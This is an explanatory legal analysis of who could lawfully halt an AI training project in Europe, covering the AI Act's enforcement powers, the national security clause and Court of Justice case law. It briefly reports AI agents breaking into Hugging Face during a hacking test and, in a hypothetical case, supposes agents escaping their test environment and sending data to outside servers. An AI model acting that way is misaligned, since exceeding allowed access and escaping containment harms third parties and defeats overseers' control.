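# Who Could Halt an AI Project in Europe? EU Competence and National Emergency Law

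## What would stopping an AI project in Europe involve?

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 states that have given some of their powers to common institutions and kept the rest. These institutions write much of the law on what companies may make and sell, including the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The states keep the police, the intelligence services and nearly all emergency powers. A company that trains an AI model in Europe therefore answers to two levels of government. If officials came to believe that the company was losing control of its model, both levels would have a reason to step in, but it is much less clear that either could lawfully order the company to stop.

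Here, a *halt* means a binding order that stops AI work already under way. A *moratorium* is a general rule that forbids everyone from doing a class of AI work for a period. Both differ from a voluntary slowdown, in which companies hold back without being ordered to.

### What a halt can consist of

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. The most direct way to halt a project is to order the developer to end the run, which technically takes one command. But developers regularly save copies of the weights so that they do not lose the whole run if a machine breaks, and anyone who holds the latest copy can continue training from it in another building or country. A lasting order therefore has to cover the copies too.

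A halt would probably also have to cover more than training. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills at the time, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Read literally, a ban on training would not have applied to that test.

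If officials doubt that the developer will obey, they can go to the data centre's operator, who can switch off the machines without the developer's help. This could also disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on the same centre. Cutting the electricity from outside would not stop the machines immediately, because data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators.

Another way to stop a project is to restrict its *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Blocking deliveries of new chips limits what a company can do later but does not stop a run already under way. Withdrawing computing time works much faster, because most developers rent at least some of their machines and the provider can cut off their access.

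The state can also take control of the company. This doesn't stop the project by itself, but the new managers can then give any of the other orders, including orders about machines abroad. A takeover takes longer to arrange, and the new managers would depend on the company's existing engineers to tell them what the model is doing.

Last, officials can order a developer to withdraw a released model. This works reasonably well when customers use the model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them. Withdrawal is the only act on the list that European authorities can use against models made elsewhere. They can bar such a model from the European market, though it would keep running in its home country.

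### What there is to stop

Stopping AI projects in Europe would currently halt little frontier training. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI machines, and both sets of figures are more than a year old, but a gap that wide is unlikely to have closed since.

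The best-known European developer is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so an order to withdraw those models would not remove copies already downloaded. In June 2025 it announced a computing service with 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris. The largest machine that Pilz and colleagues recorded, in the United States, had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

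The foreign laboratories also have offices in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic (the US developer of the Claude models) have companies in Dublin that deal with European customers, and Google DeepMind has researchers in Paris. European authorities could send orders to these offices, but closing them would not interrupt a training run in Texas. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own large data centres in Ireland and several other member states and rent out the machines in them, so a training run in the EU may well use American-owned equipment.

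Public money has paid for a third group of machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the EU also helps fund others in Finland, Italy and Spain. Restricting access to these machines might put pressure on the companies that use them. In April 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, also set out a plan for up to five "gigafactories". If built and filled, each would hold about 100,000 chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER.

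Whether Europe should try to catch up is disputed. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts in a personal capacity, covers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a frontier project would cost so much. If governments follow that advice, Europe would have few large training runs to halt for some years. A legal power to halt them would still matter for the exceptions and for foreign companies that come to Europe for electricity and land.

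### Who holds which powers

The EU has no general power to govern. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) it may act only where the member states have given it the power to do so, and everything else stays with them. Lawyers call such a power a *competence*. A second treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), sorts competences by strength:

- In a few fields the EU's competence is exclusive, and states may not legislate on their own unless the EU lets them. Customs, foreign trade and the competition rules of the internal market are the main ones here.
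- In a longer list competence is shared: the states may legislate to the extent that the EU has not. The internal market, energy, consumer protection and the environment all fall in this group.
- In some fields, industry and civil protection among them, the EU may support what the states do but may not harmonise their laws.

AI appears on none of the lists. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its internal market power, reasoning that 27 different sets of AI rules would obstruct trade. The EU has some of its weakest powers in civil protection, the field that covers disaster response and might be expected to include a power to deal with an AI emergency.

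Four EU institutions share the work. The Commission proposes laws and supervises how states and companies apply them. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and has specific powers over the companies that provide them. The Council, made up of a minister from each national government, and the European Parliament, whose directly elected members are called MEPs, adopt most laws together. The Court of Justice decides what the treaties mean and can annul an EU act that goes beyond them. Making a law this way is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

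The Council usually decides by *qualified majority*, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a measure only if there are at least four of them, so the three largest countries together cannot stop a measure that all the others want. Foreign and security policy and taxation mostly require unanimity, so one government can block a decision.

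The EU can act quickly through an *implementing act*, a decision by which the Commission, or sometimes the Council, applies an existing law without a new legislative procedure. A committee of national officials normally votes on the Commission's draft first, but some laws let the Commission act at once in urgent cases and consult the committee afterwards. An implementing act can do only what its parent law provides for, so it could halt an AI project only if a law already granted that power. The EU also has no police force that could enter a data centre and turn off the machines. If a company defied an EU order, the Commission could fine it where the law allows, but the state where the machines are located would have to take any physical action.

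All of this is subject to Article 4(2) TEU, which requires the EU to respect its members' "essential State functions" and provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaties do not define national security, and the Court of Justice has not treated it as a blanket exemption from EU law.

How officials describe the danger could therefore affect who gets to deal with it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle on 25 August 2026 that the EU considers loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks, as Cakirtekin (2026) reported for the Anadolu Agency. She also pointed to the AI Act, which requires providers to keep assessing risks. A national government could agree that loss of control is a security risk and conclude, for that reason, that the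 Commission has no authority over it.

### The speech of 16 September 2026

Three weeks later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the subject in her State of the Union address to the Parliament in Strasbourg. The address has no legal force. The treaties do not require it, according to a briefing by the Parliament's research service (EPRS (2026)); it goes back to a 2010 agreement between the Commission and the Parliament. In it, the president accounts for the past year and announces priorities for the next.

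Von der Leyen warned that models now in development would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned of self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. She referred to the Hugging Face incident, as Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) recorded, and added that the chief executives of the leading companies were themselves saying it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She described this slowdown with the phrase "pace the frontier", which came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The week before, he had called for companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported his call.

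Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described von der Leyen as backing calls for a pause, and noted that this set her against US President Donald Trump, who has dismissed the alarm. "Pause" is stronger than anything in the passages that Reuters quoted. The European Commission's own list of the speech's initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), is more modest still. It has two entries on frontier risk: to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and to continue work with partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as such partners. The list contains no power to order a halt and no plan to propose such a power, so the companies would decide whether to slow down and by how much.

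The dates also suggest the Commission's priorities. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reported that the Commission had promised its initiatives for AI in five industrial sectors for November, while the meeting with the laboratories had no date.

Competition law is the one matter on which such a meeting could produce something concrete. If rival laboratories agreed to slow down, they might breach Article 101 TFEU, which prohibits agreements that limit technical development unless they meet the conditions for an exemption. The Commission enforces that article and could tell the companies what it would tolerate, but its list of initiatives does not mention the issue.

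Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, praised the speech for its directness. But he told Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, that Brussels still lacked red lines and had no credible answer for cases where nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute had a different objection. She disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric copied almost wholesale. Soares and Jahangir also noticed that Europe's ambition had changed. In 2025 the official line was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence, but von der Leyen now said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it.

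MEPs were divided, according to Euronews's *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), with sceptics noting that most leading developers are outside Europe. That is a fair objection to any European halt of training, but a weaker one to controls on what foreign companies release or run in the EU. Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party who worked on the AI Act, complained to Politico that the Commission's whole way of working does not suit such rapid change and that enforcement of the Act is behind where it should be, as relayed in Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*. He proposed rules on AI companies' liability for damage, which apply after the harm has occurred.

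AI was a side issue in the debate, judging by *САЩ и Китай инвестират, ние*, an account on the Bulgarian site Таралеж. Jordan Bardella, who leads the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, complained that the United States and China invest while Europe regulates. Valérie Hayer, leader of the liberal Renew group, wanted large-scale funding for AI. Neither position implies a power to stop AI projects.

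### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has its headquarters, board and most of its engineers in member state A. It is training a frontier model in a data centre in member state B, where it rents the machines from an operator that also serves other customers. This arrangement is plausible, since Mistral, a French company, announced in February 2026 that it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden.

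Several weeks into the run, officials receive evidence that agents built on the half-trained model have escaped their test environment and sent data to outside servers. They fear the developer is losing control of the model. The developer says it has fixed the fault, and it declines to stop the run. Nobody has been hurt, the model is not on the market, and it has no military purpose. Copies of the weights are stored in both countries.

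| Act | Who would receive the order | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the training run | The developer's management | A |
| Shutting the data centre or cutting its power | The data centre's operator, or the electricity company | B |
| Withdrawing computing time | The company that rents out the machines | B, possibly with a parent company outside the EU |
| Taking control of the company | The developer's managers and shareholders | A, though shareholders may be anywhere |
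| Withdrawing the model | The developer and any distributors | Nothing to withdraw yet |

The people who understand the model are in country A and the machines are in country B. An inspector from A has no authority to enter the building in B, and B's government may know only how much electricity the run uses. The Commission can write to the company in either country.

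## What can be ordered under the AI Act, and by whom?

If the Commission wrote to the developer, its letter would need a legal basis, most obviously the AI Act. Who can use the Act's powers depends on whether the target is a model or a system. A *model* is the trained network, while an *AI system* is a product built on a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. The Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes.

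### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) contains two rules that are easy to confuse. Under one, here called the competence clause, the Act does not "in any event, affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". A government that has a national security power covering an AI company keeps that power, and it may entrust the work to any type of entity, public or private. The clause does not create such a power.

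The other rule, here called the purpose exclusion, excludes AI systems from the Act if companies or authorities supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor that builds targeting software for an army as well as the army itself.

The purpose exclusion depends on what the AI is for, not on why an official wants to stop it. If a government fears that a commercial chatbot could help attackers shut down hospitals, the Act still applies, because the chatbot is a civilian product. To depart from the Act, the government would have to rely on the competence clause and argue that its order is a matter of national security, a claim that the Court of Justice can examine.

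In Recital 24 of the Act's preamble, the legislators based the national security exclusion on Article 4(2) TEU and the particular needs of security work. For military AI, they added that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force.

Under the same recital, a company that sells a system to both civilians and an army must comply with the Act. If the police start using a system built for the military, the Act applies from then on, and the police must ensure that it complies. An army can use a civilian product without being bound by the Act, but the seller keeps its duties towards everyone else. A defence contract therefore does not remove a developer from the Commission's authority.

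The purpose exclusion refers only to AI systems, although the Act's opening lines on scope treat general-purpose models as a separate category (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Read literally, the exclusion would not cover a model that a company trained solely for a defence ministry. The ministry could still invoke the competence clause.

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A Council compromise text later that year added an exclusion for national security, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, describes in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*. The text carries Slovenia's name because Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency and drafted for all the governments, so it does not show which of them had pressed for the change.

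*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) dates the final wording of the national security exclusion to the last stage of negotiations with the Parliament, and finds almost the same words in a 2021 Council draft on the privacy of electronic communications. Vogiatzoglou reads both as the governments' answer to a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court confined the national security exception to state activities that involve no private company. If so, the Court may yet interpret the exclusion more narrowly than the governments intended. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) concludes from the same judgment that the treaty did not oblige the legislators to exempt national security at all.

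These critics worry mainly that surveillance tools will escape scrutiny. ECNL argued that nobody can know in advance that a technology will serve only national security, and pointed to Pegasus, spyware that was sold for that purpose but allegedly also used in ordinary policing. The same difficulty makes the purpose exclusion less important for a halt, because it covers only products meant "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. Frontier developers sell to almost everyone, so nearly all of their products remain under the Act.

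### From an alert to a withdrawal

Under Article 88 a national authority that is worried about a general-purpose model can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

The Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. They must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, and they must set out the facts and their reasoning. The Commission may then investigate once it has informed the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can also investigate without an alert.

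The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91, which the Commission used in August 2026. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, either to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The article does not give officials a right to enter the company's buildings.

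The last step is Article 93, under which the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate:

- compliance with the basic duties of model providers, such as keeping technical documentation;
- steps to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

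Only the mitigation measures expressly depend on an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask for a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, without having evaluated the model. It would still have to show that the withdrawal was necessary, which would be hard to do in court without an evaluation. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

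A company that declines a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine, even though the word suggests that it may refuse. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure, and Recital 169 lists this failure among the breaches that fines should punish.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the ceiling for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A developer that has spent several times that sum on a model might pay the fine rather than comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but only allows the Commission to impose fines. Before imposing one, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. None of these articles allows the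 Commission to take the model offline itself.

The United States recently forced a withdrawal much faster. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released a new model, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and a more restricted version. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access was restored worldwide by 1 July. The department relied on export controls, which are a general security power, and published no specific finding. By contrast, the Commission's power is written for AI models, and the Commission would have to give reasons and face review by the Court.

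### What the Commission can enforce today

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less power over those models until then.

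No Article 93 measure seems to have become public so far. This is weak evidence that none has been taken, because Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests and a company under pressure has reasons to settle quietly.

The Commission has also sought a faster tool, the power to order interim measures by decision in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. It included this power in draft procedural rules, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The power would be the closest thing to an emergency order in the AI Act's rules on models. The Commission planned to adopt the rules as an implementing act, and Article 101 authorises it to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings about fines. A company could therefore argue that a power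 to issue urgent orders is more than a procedural detail and that only the Parliament and the Council could create it.

### Who supervises AI systems

For AI systems, the Act relies on the enforcement system of EU product safety law. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which use the powers in a 2019 regulation on the safety of products in general, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. These powers include inspecting premises unannounced and requiring a company to destroy a product or make it unusable.

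An authority that believes a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights has to evaluate it. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from its national market and must tell the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If there is an objection, the ban stays in force while the Commission decides whether it was justified, which it must do within six months of being told. If the ban was justified, every member state has to act against the system; otherwise, the state that imposed the ban has to lift it. An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, subject to a similar review.

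Since July 2026 this national route has been closed for many of the best-known products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gave the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT therefore falls under the AI Office, while a start-up's product built on another company's model generally stays with the national authorities. Whoever made the model, the national authorities also remain responsible for systems in products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and for systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks.

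A national authority that suspects a breach by one of the transferred systems can ask the AI Office to step in. Under Article 75, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before the AI Office restricts or withdraws a system, it has to notify the authority of each market concerned.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over these systems. Under Article 75a, its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is needed. The AI Office can also impose a penalty for each day a company fails to comply, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

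Oddly, the AI Office may therefore enter a developer's offices to investigate its chatbot but has no such right under the provisions on the model the chatbot runs on.

Both the AI Office and the national authorities also have few rules to enforce against systems at present. The strictest duties, those for "high-risk" systems, were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Until then the main rules are the bans on certain harmful practices and the transparency duties towards users. One of the postponed duties requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments worldwide and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He objects that such provisions rarely settle who may stop a system and when.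 This duty covers how manufacturers must design a system and does not entitle any authority to stop one.

### The hypothetical case under the AI Act

The purpose exclusion does not apply to the hypothetical developer, because its model has no military purpose. The competence clause does not change any national security powers that countries A and B already have.

The Commission would have difficulty using the Act because the model is still in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's best counter-argument is in its own *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which explains that a model also counts as being on the market if the developer builds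 it into its own system and puts that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. If the developer had already set its agents to work on its own software, the Commission could argue that the model was in service. But these agents escaped from a test environment, and testing looks much more like development.

If the Commission won that argument, it could evaluate the model and request mitigation measures. The Act doesn't define "mitigation measures", so a pause in training might well count as one, though the developer would surely contest that reading.

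Country A's market surveillance authority could do even less. Because the same company made the agents and the model, the AI Office has exclusive competence over the agents, if the Act covers them at all. Country A could only send the Office a request. Country B has the machines but nobody it could give an order to under the Act. The Act's duties fall on providers, users, importers, distributors and a few others in the supply chain, and a company that only rents out computers is none of these. AI Office inspectors could not shut the data centre by sealing it. They may enter only the premises of the company under investigation, and may seal them only for as long as the inspection requires.

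This would change if the developer released the finished model. The Commission could then proceed from requesting information to ordering the model's withdrawal from the market in all 27 EU countries. The developer would lose its European customers, but it could keep the weights in both countries and continue training.

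## How far does the national security clause reach?

The AI Act does not change the member states' national security powers. Whether EU law could still limit country A's or country B's use of such a power against the hypothetical developer therefore depends on Article 4(2) TEU. The Lisbon reforms of 2009 added that article's statement that national security is each state's "sole responsibility" to the treaty.

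Governments tend to read the national security clause to mean that once a measure protects national security, EU law stops applying and the EU's judges have no jurisdiction. Opponents answer that "sole responsibility" only means that national authorities make and carry out the decisions, and that they must still obey any EU law on the subject. The Court of Justice has mostly rejected the governments' reading, though it has left them more room in military matters.

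### Invoking security does not switch EU law off

*ZZ* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived lawfully in the United Kingdom, then a member state, since 1990. In 2005, while he was abroad, the government cancelled his right to live there, and a year later border officials turned him back. A special tribunal upheld the refusal because it believed he had been involved with an Algerian armed group, but it put most of its reasons in a judgment he could not read. The Court of Justice held that a decision does not escape EU law merely because it concerns state security. As a French citizen, ZZ had residence rights under EU law, so the British judges had to make sure he learned at least the essence of the case against him. Britain could still keep him out if its reasons were good enough.

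In *Commission v Austria* (2018), the Court ruled against Austria for giving the production of its passports, identity cards and residence permits to one Vienna company, a former state printing works, without inviting bids from the rest of the EU. Austria argued that open competition would expose secret information. The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but it required Austria to prove that it could not have protected them in a competition. Austria could have admitted only bidders who met strict security and confidentiality conditions, and it failed to show why that would not have been enough.

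In April 2020 the Court decided the asylum relocation cases, in which three governments had refused to apply a 2015 Council scheme to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic took twelve people, and Poland and Hungary took none, citing their responsibility for internal security. The Court noted that the scheme already allowed a state to reject anyone it had good reason to consider dangerous. A government therefore had to assess people one by one, with specific evidence, and could not refuse the whole scheme in the name of security. The Court added that the treaties contain no general exception for security measures, only specific ones for exceptional and clearly defined situations, as it had already said in 1986 in a case about a policewoman in Northern Ireland.

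In all three disputes the state was using its own officials or spending its own money. EU law still applied, because the EU already had rules on citizens' residence, public purchasing and asylum. In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union cited all three cases when it ruled that the mere fact that a state has acted to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

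### When the order goes to a company

The formula comes from two judgments on surveillance, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. British ministers had used a 1984 law to make telecoms operators give the intelligence agencies bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. French and Belgian law required operators to store similar data about everyone, in case investigators needed it later.

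A 2002 EU directive protects the privacy of electronic communications, but it does not cover state activities concerning public security, defence and state security. Several governments argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that the work of intelligence services is an essential state function and so falls within the member states' exclusive competence. The Court held that the directive does apply when a law makes operators store data or hand it over, because such a law regulates what operators do with their customers' data. If an intelligence service intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on operators, the directive does not apply, and the service is subject only to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

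Once the directive applied, the British practice was unlawful, even though its purpose was national security. The French and Belgian governments did somewhat better. The extracts in *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, show that a government may order operators to keep everyone's data while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can renew it. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists.

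In 2006, however, the Court had struck down a Commission decision on airlines' transfers of passenger data to the US border authorities, because the general data protection directive of the time did not cover processing for public security. Governments cited this precedent in 2020 because the airlines were private companies. The judges replied that the older directive had excluded security processing regardless of who carried it out, whereas the 2002 directive required a distinction on that basis. How EU law treats an order to a company may therefore depend partly on the wording of the law in question.

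### What counts as national security

*La Quadrature du Net* also gave the EU its first general definition of national security. In the passage that Vogiatzoglou quotes, the Court says it means protecting the state's essential functions and society's most basic interests. This covers preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social order, and above all acts, such as terrorism, that directly endanger society, its people or the state.

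The Court ranked national security above the other interests that the directive recognises, including the fight against serious crime and the protection of public security. It can therefore justify deeper intrusions into people's rights. The Court held that threats to national security differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. In 2022, in a case that arose from a murder in Ireland, the Commission suggested that judges might treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security, but the Court rejected the idea.

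Vogiatzoglou doubts that the line between national and public security is workable. EU law defines public security in very similar terms, and one EU regulation's definition mentions the survival of the population. On her reading, the two differ mostly in severity and time. A threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. It is hard to say when one becomes the other. A government that wanted to halt an AI project would have little chance of showing a threat to national security without evidence about the specific model and company. General worry about advanced AI looks more like the permanent background risk that the Court classed as a matter of public security.

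### Soldiers and a parliamentary inquiry

A complete exemption for national security would most obviously cover armies. B. K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty at his barracks (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-742/19*, 2021). The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid him an allowance of 20% of basic salary for the remaining hours. He claimed overtime, and Slovenia's supreme court asked whether the EU directive on working time covered soldiers. Germany, France and Spain also took part in the case (van der Jeught, *The EU directive on working time and the military*, 2022).

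The Court held that Article 4(2) does not put soldiers' working time beyond EU law, but that EU law must not hinder armies in performing their essential functions and must take account of the threats each state faces. FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021) lists four situations in which the working time directive does not apply, including actual military operations and work so particular that no staff rota could cover it. The most interesting one for AI concerns exceptional events so grave that the state must take measures indispensable to protect the life, health and safety of the community, where following all the directive's rules would jeopardise those measures.

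Some military decisions fall entirely outside EU law. In *Dory* (2003), the Court declined to apply EU equal treatment rules to Germany's men-only conscription, because a state's basic choices about how to organise its defence are for that state to make.

In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the national security exclusion in the EU's data protection regulation strictly. Austria's parliament had set up a committee to find out whether politicians had influenced the domestic security service. The committee published the full name of a witness, an undercover police officer who had asked to remain anonymous, and he complained to the data protection authority. According to the Austrian and Czech submissions, an inquiry into a security service is itself a national security activity. The Court held that the exclusion depends on the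 kind of activity, whoever carries it out, and that investigating possible political influence over the service does not count as protecting national security. The regulation therefore applied, subject to a final check by the Austrian court. In earlier cases the Court had also refused to treat drivers' penalty points or the filming of vote counts as national security matters.

An order to halt an AI project would not fall under the national security clause merely because an interior ministry or intelligence service issued it. A court would look at the order's purpose and the kind of activity it regulated.

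### An order about technology

The dispute closest to an AI halt is about Huawei equipment in Estonian mobile networks. In 2022 the telecoms operator Elisa Eesti applied for permission to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The regulator refused because it considered Huawei a high-risk supplier and a danger to national security. Elisa filed a complaint on 1 December 2022, the law firm Cobalt notes. The administrative court in Tallinn then asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether such restrictions fall solely under the member states' security powers. The case could also affect Denmark's telecoms security law, according to a Danish Ministry for Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness statement summarised in MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026).

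In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, proposed an answer. According to Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026), Estonia may exclude the equipment but must still comply with EU law. It must assess the specific equipment and show a "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious" risk, and general suspicion of the manufacturer's country of origin is not enough. Companies that are disproportionately burdened may be entitled to compensation.

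Jones Day expected the judgment before the end of 2026. If the judges follow the opinion, they will apply the reasoning of the surveillance cases to an ordinary decision about what technology a private company may run. They may not follow it, since judges sometimes disagree with Advocates General. The opinion is also more favourable to governments than its language on proportionality may suggest, because it would allow a state to act against a technology on the basis of what a supplier might do with it later.

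### The three treaty exceptions

The TFEU allows member states to depart from EU rules for security reasons in certain situations. Three of its articles come up most often.

Article 72 preserves the states' responsibility for law and order and internal security. By its wording, it applies only to the part of the treaty on borders, asylum, migration and cooperation between police forces and courts. Poland and Hungary relied on it in the relocation cases and lost because they could not show that they needed to depart from the scheme. A dispute about an AI company would normally be decided under the internal market rules, to which Article 72 does not apply.

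Article 346 gives states two permissions. First, a state may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Country A could rely on this to keep an intelligence file on the developer from the Commission, although *Commission v Austria* shows that it could not use secrecy to justify ignoring every other rule. Second, a state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. This permission applies to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously. These measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military.

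The Court reads the arms exception narrowly. When Italy bought helicopters from the Italian manufacturer Agusta without a competition, it argued that the armed forces might use some of them. The Court held in 2008 that a possible military use was not enough, because the helicopters were meant for civilian services. A general-purpose AI model is in much the same position, and the hypothetical model has no military purpose. A model trained solely to guide weapons would fit the exception better, and the 1958 list includes electronic equipment for military use.

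Article 347 covers serious internal disturbances affecting law and order, war, serious international tension that amounts to a threat of war, and duties that a state has accepted to maintain peace. It requires member states to consult each other so that the emergency measures a state may have to take in these situations do not disrupt the internal market. If the Commission or another government believes that a state is abusing Article 346 or 347, it can go straight to the Court of Justice, which hears the case in private.

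Governments have rarely tested Article 347 in court. In 1994 Greece imposed a trade embargo on the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia in a dispute over the new state's name and symbols. The Commission sued, but the Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case was pending. Advocate General Francis Jacobs argued that judges should ask only whether Greece could reasonably have seen a threat of war from its own point of view. Greece lifted the embargo before the Court could rule. If judges adopted Jacobs's approach, a government that met the article's conditions would have a great deal of freedom.

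The hypothetical incident does not meet the article's conditions, since some data has left a test environment but nobody has been hurt. Invoking the article would be more plausible if the agents had knocked out a power grid or a payment system and public order were breaking down, but by then halting the training run might no longer contain the damage.

### Would a halt order fall outside EU law?

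Suppose country A orders the developer to stop and country B orders the data centre's operator to cut the developer off. Both governments say their orders are matters of national security and that no EU rule applies to them. No court has ruled on a halt to AI work or on the national security clause in the AI Act, so whether the governments are right has to be worked out from the older cases.

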